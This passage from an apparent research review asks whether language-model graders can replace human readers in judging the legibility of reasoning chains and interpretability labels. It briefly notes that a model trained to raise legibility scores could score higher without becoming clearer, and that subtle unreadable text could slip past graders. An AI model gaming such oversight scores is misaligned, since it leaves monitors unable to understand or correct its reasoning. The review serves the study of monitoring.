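| List of visible features | 4.99 | 4.97 |
| If-then rules | 4.92 | 4.95 |
| Formal logic | 3.97 | 4.94 |

Formal logic was almost as concise as the list of features but clearly harder to read. Many computed measures of parsimony are based only on length, so they would not have shown this difference.

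### One mistaken chain, two verdicts

Emmons and colleagues give their grader an example that shows how much the first two rubrics differ. A model has to find the longest side of the same triangle. It applies the Pythagorean theorem and gets 5. It then rejects this result, applies "Newton's law of triangles", and takes the cube root of 25 to get 2.92. It still gives 5 as its final answer.

The chain cites a law that doesn't exist, but anyone who knows some school geometry can follow what the model did. Emmons and colleagues give the chain 4 for legibility and 4 for coverage. A shorter version that stopped at the first 5 would get the same scores, so their rubric rates the two as equally readable. The shorter version should rate higher by Tang and colleagues' criteria, because the longer one contains the invented law and a wrong intermediate result.

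Emmons and colleagues' definition is better suited to monitoring. A person can catch the invented "Newton's law of triangles" only because the text is clear, so lowering the score for it would treat a readable mistake as an unreadable one. Tang and colleagues' criterion has some justification too, since a reader might waste time looking up the law. But their grader gives a single verdict, which can favour a chain of reasoning because it is clearer, better structured or more reliable. Their model won most of the comparisons on 90 competition problems, and they concluded that human readers find its reasoning easier to follow. It could also have won because it made fewer mistakes, and the judge was a language model, not a human.

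### Letting a weaker model finish the chain

Another approach is to test whether a less capable reader can use the text. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 chains from 12 reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school admission questions. They measured three things that can make a chain tedious:

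- length, in sentences and in tokens (words or pieces of words)
- repetition, the share of sentences that nearly duplicate an earlier one in meaning
- backtracking, the number of steps at which the model abandons an approach, as counted by another language model

They then gave a small language model the beginning of each chain and asked it to finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer beginnings and averaged the small model's accuracy to get the chain's score, which they call first-order transfer utility. For example, if the small model fails after reading a quarter or half of a chain but succeeds after reading three quarters or all of it, the chain scores 2 out of 4, or 0.5. The actual test used 50 points along each chain instead of four.

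A chain that gave away the answer in its first sentence would do very well on this measure. A second measure therefore checks how evenly the help is spread:

$$\text{Second-order utility} = \frac{-\sum_x h(x)\log h(x)}{\log 50}$$

Here h(x) is the share of chains for which the small model first succeeds at point x. The result is 0 if the first success always comes at the same point and 1 if first successes are spread evenly over all 50 points.

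The table shows how five of the 12 models ranked, with 1 as the best rank in each column:

| Model | Accuracy | Shortness | Least repetition | Least backtracking | First-order transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

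No model ranked in the top three on every measure. Longer chains generally helped the small models more. Roytburg and colleagues also report that the best-performing models ranked lowest for transfer. This is true of GPT-OSS-120B but not of Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the three most accurate models. Across all the chains, accuracy had a fairly weak negative correlation with transfer (−.39).

In mathematics, the transfer scores were linked to how well a small model could check a chain as well as finish it. When the researchers planted errors in the chains, a small model looking for mistakes raised fewer false alarms on chains from models with high transfer scores. On the science questions, this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for length, probably because the small model didn't know enough science to check the facts.

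GPT-OSS-120B ranked second to last for transfer, but Emmons and colleagues' grader gave it 99.7% of the available marks for legibility. These results are compatible, because legibility concerns whether the text makes sense, while transfer depends more on whether it includes enough steps. But the grader also found few gaps in chains that small models struggled to continue, giving GPT-OSS-120B 96.7% for coverage. A capable grader may not notice a missing step that it can fill in itself, though the two studies shared only some of their problems and a low rank doesn't mean a low score.

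A small model is still a poor substitute for a human reader. Reasoning chains from OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 tokens, which would take most people at least 15 minutes to read. A small model doesn't get tired or bored, so a long, repetitive chain can help it but lose a human reader's attention. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that legibility may differ between models and people, and they did not test the transfer scores on human readers.

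### Labels for a model's internal features

Language models also write and grade explanations of what happens inside other models. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 label every neuron in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 read passages that showed where a neuron was active and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activity on each word of other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

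Suppose the label is "winter weather" and the passage is "heavy snow fell overnight". The neuron's real activity on the four words is 2, 10, 0 and 0, and GPT-4 predicts 5, 10, 5 and 0. After subtracting the averages, 3 and 5, the correlation is:

$$r = \frac{(-1)(0) + (7)(5) + (-3)(0) + (-3)(-5)}{\sqrt{68 \times 50}} = \frac{50}{58.3} \approx .86$$

The label gets a high score because GPT-4 predicted the peak at the right word. This is a prediction test in which a language model takes the reader's place. Scoring later became about 150 times cheaper, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), partly because the scorer now often has a simpler task. In detection, it uses the label to classify whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it classifies whether the marked words in a passage fit the label. Researchers mostly use these scores to compare sparse autoencoders, which supply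 the features.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) soon cast doubt on the labels by finding high error rates even among the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) later cast doubt on the scores themselves. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they found that features from networks with random weights often score about as well as features from trained ones. A feature can therefore score well even if it plays no part in anything the model has learned.

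van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, showed that the scores depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. In one small model, the random choice of passages accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, the kind that Bills and colleagues introduced, while the design of the autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. The ten best-scoring features in one random draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best in another. Detection was the most stable method, and fuzzing was unreliable throughout.

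Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that a simple rule can beat the language models at fuzzing without reading the label. In a large public collection of GPT-2 features, the software put an average of 3.6 marks on passages where the feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. A rule that only counted marks had a balanced accuracy of .969, compared with .838 for the language models. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on active and inactive passages, so guessing gives .5.) The rule had to know how many marks the inactive passages had, but a version without that information still scored .902 on new features, compared with .844 for the language models.

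Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and did not show that published rankings are wrong. In a test without these clues, a scoring model's predictions had an average correlation of .331 with the real activity when the model read the right labels and .013 when it read labels from other features, so the labels did contain information. As of 2026, a high score alone is weak evidence for a label. Chen recommends reporting the score beside the best score possible without reading the label.

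Two studies have tested feature labels on people. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people read a label and chose which of two similar texts activated the feature. They averaged 43.67 out of 50 with the best labelling method and 31.67 with another, when guessing would give 25. Some automatic labels are clearly useful to people. But in *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a study of 24 AI experts, accurate labels often misled readers with extra detail. One feature responded to variants of "expected to", and its label added a remark about predictions of future events. A person might take such a remark as the main point, even if a scoring model ignores it.

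### How often do models and people agree?

How a language model arrives at its scores might not matter if they match people's scores closely enough. Three further studies have measured how closely models match people on other tasks. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a model judged how similar two feature descriptions were. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), models graded legal reasoning about human rights cases. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people and a language model predicted GPT-4's yes/no answers to follow-up questions.

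| What the model judged | Source | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility of an explanation | Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues | Rank correlation of .73 |
| Conciseness of an explanation | Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues | Rank correlation of .50 |
| Whether a chain backtracks | Roytburg and colleagues | Kappa of .71 |
| How many steps backtrack | Roytburg and colleagues | Kappa of .23 |
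| Similarity of two descriptions | *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* | 81% |
| Quality of legal reasoning | *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* | Rank correlations of .16 to .33 |
| GPT-4's next answer | *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* | About 60% |

A rank correlation is 1 when the model and the people put the items in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The .73 for comprehensibility is the most encouraging figure for automatic grading, but much of that agreement may mean only that both the model and the people found formal logic harder to read than English. A quarter of the 192 explanations compared were in formal logic, and the model scored almost all the others close to 5. The human scores also came from three researchers, although the rubric is about readers who are not experts.

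The legal study shows that agreement between models is a poor substitute for agreement with people. Three model judges agreed with one another much more than three human annotators did on how comprehensive the reasoning was (.41 compared with .09, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet each judge matched the human average only weakly. This is partly because the annotators disagreed so much that no judge could have closely matched their average.

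The prediction study is the most relevant if understanding is an ability, because it compares what people and a model could do with the same explanation. The model made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, whether or not they had read GPT-4's explanation. With two possible answers, random guesses would match about half the time. The explanations raised people's confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. A researcher who used the model in place of these people would have learned little about which explanations helped them.

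### Text that a model can follow and a person cannot

A language model grader can read German, decode scrambled text and fill in a missing line of algebra, so its ability to follow a text is weak evidence that a person could. Emmons and colleagues' rubric deals with this partly by instructing the grader to give German reasoning a 0 for legibility if the question was in English, even if the reasoning is complete.

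Such instructions seem to work in obvious cases. When Emmons and colleagues encoded chains, rewrote them in an invented language or swapped words for nonsense, legibility scores fell to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. Coverage scores fell when they deleted steps. But they checked the scores against their own expectations, not against ratings from readers, and real chains may become unreadable in less obvious ways. Hewitt and colleagues' machine-only synonym "lack" made language models write short answers, but a grader might see nothing wrong with it because it is an ordinary English word in an ordinary sentence.

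Missing steps are harder to address by instructing the grader, because it has to estimate what a person would find obvious. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the grader's ability determines which steps a chain can skip and still get full marks. If developers switch to a more capable grader, coverage scores could rise even though the chains are no easier for people to follow.

Emmons and colleagues propose using the scores to detect changes, such as when a new training method makes a model's reasoning less readable. The evidence supports this more modest use better than using the scores to certify that people can understand the text. The comparison works only if developers keep the same grader or regrade the old reasoning with the new one. Emmons and colleagues also advise against training a model to raise its scores, since it could learn to score higher without becoming clearer to people.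 Developers can check for this by having people regrade a small sample, as Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues did with about 4% of their explanations.
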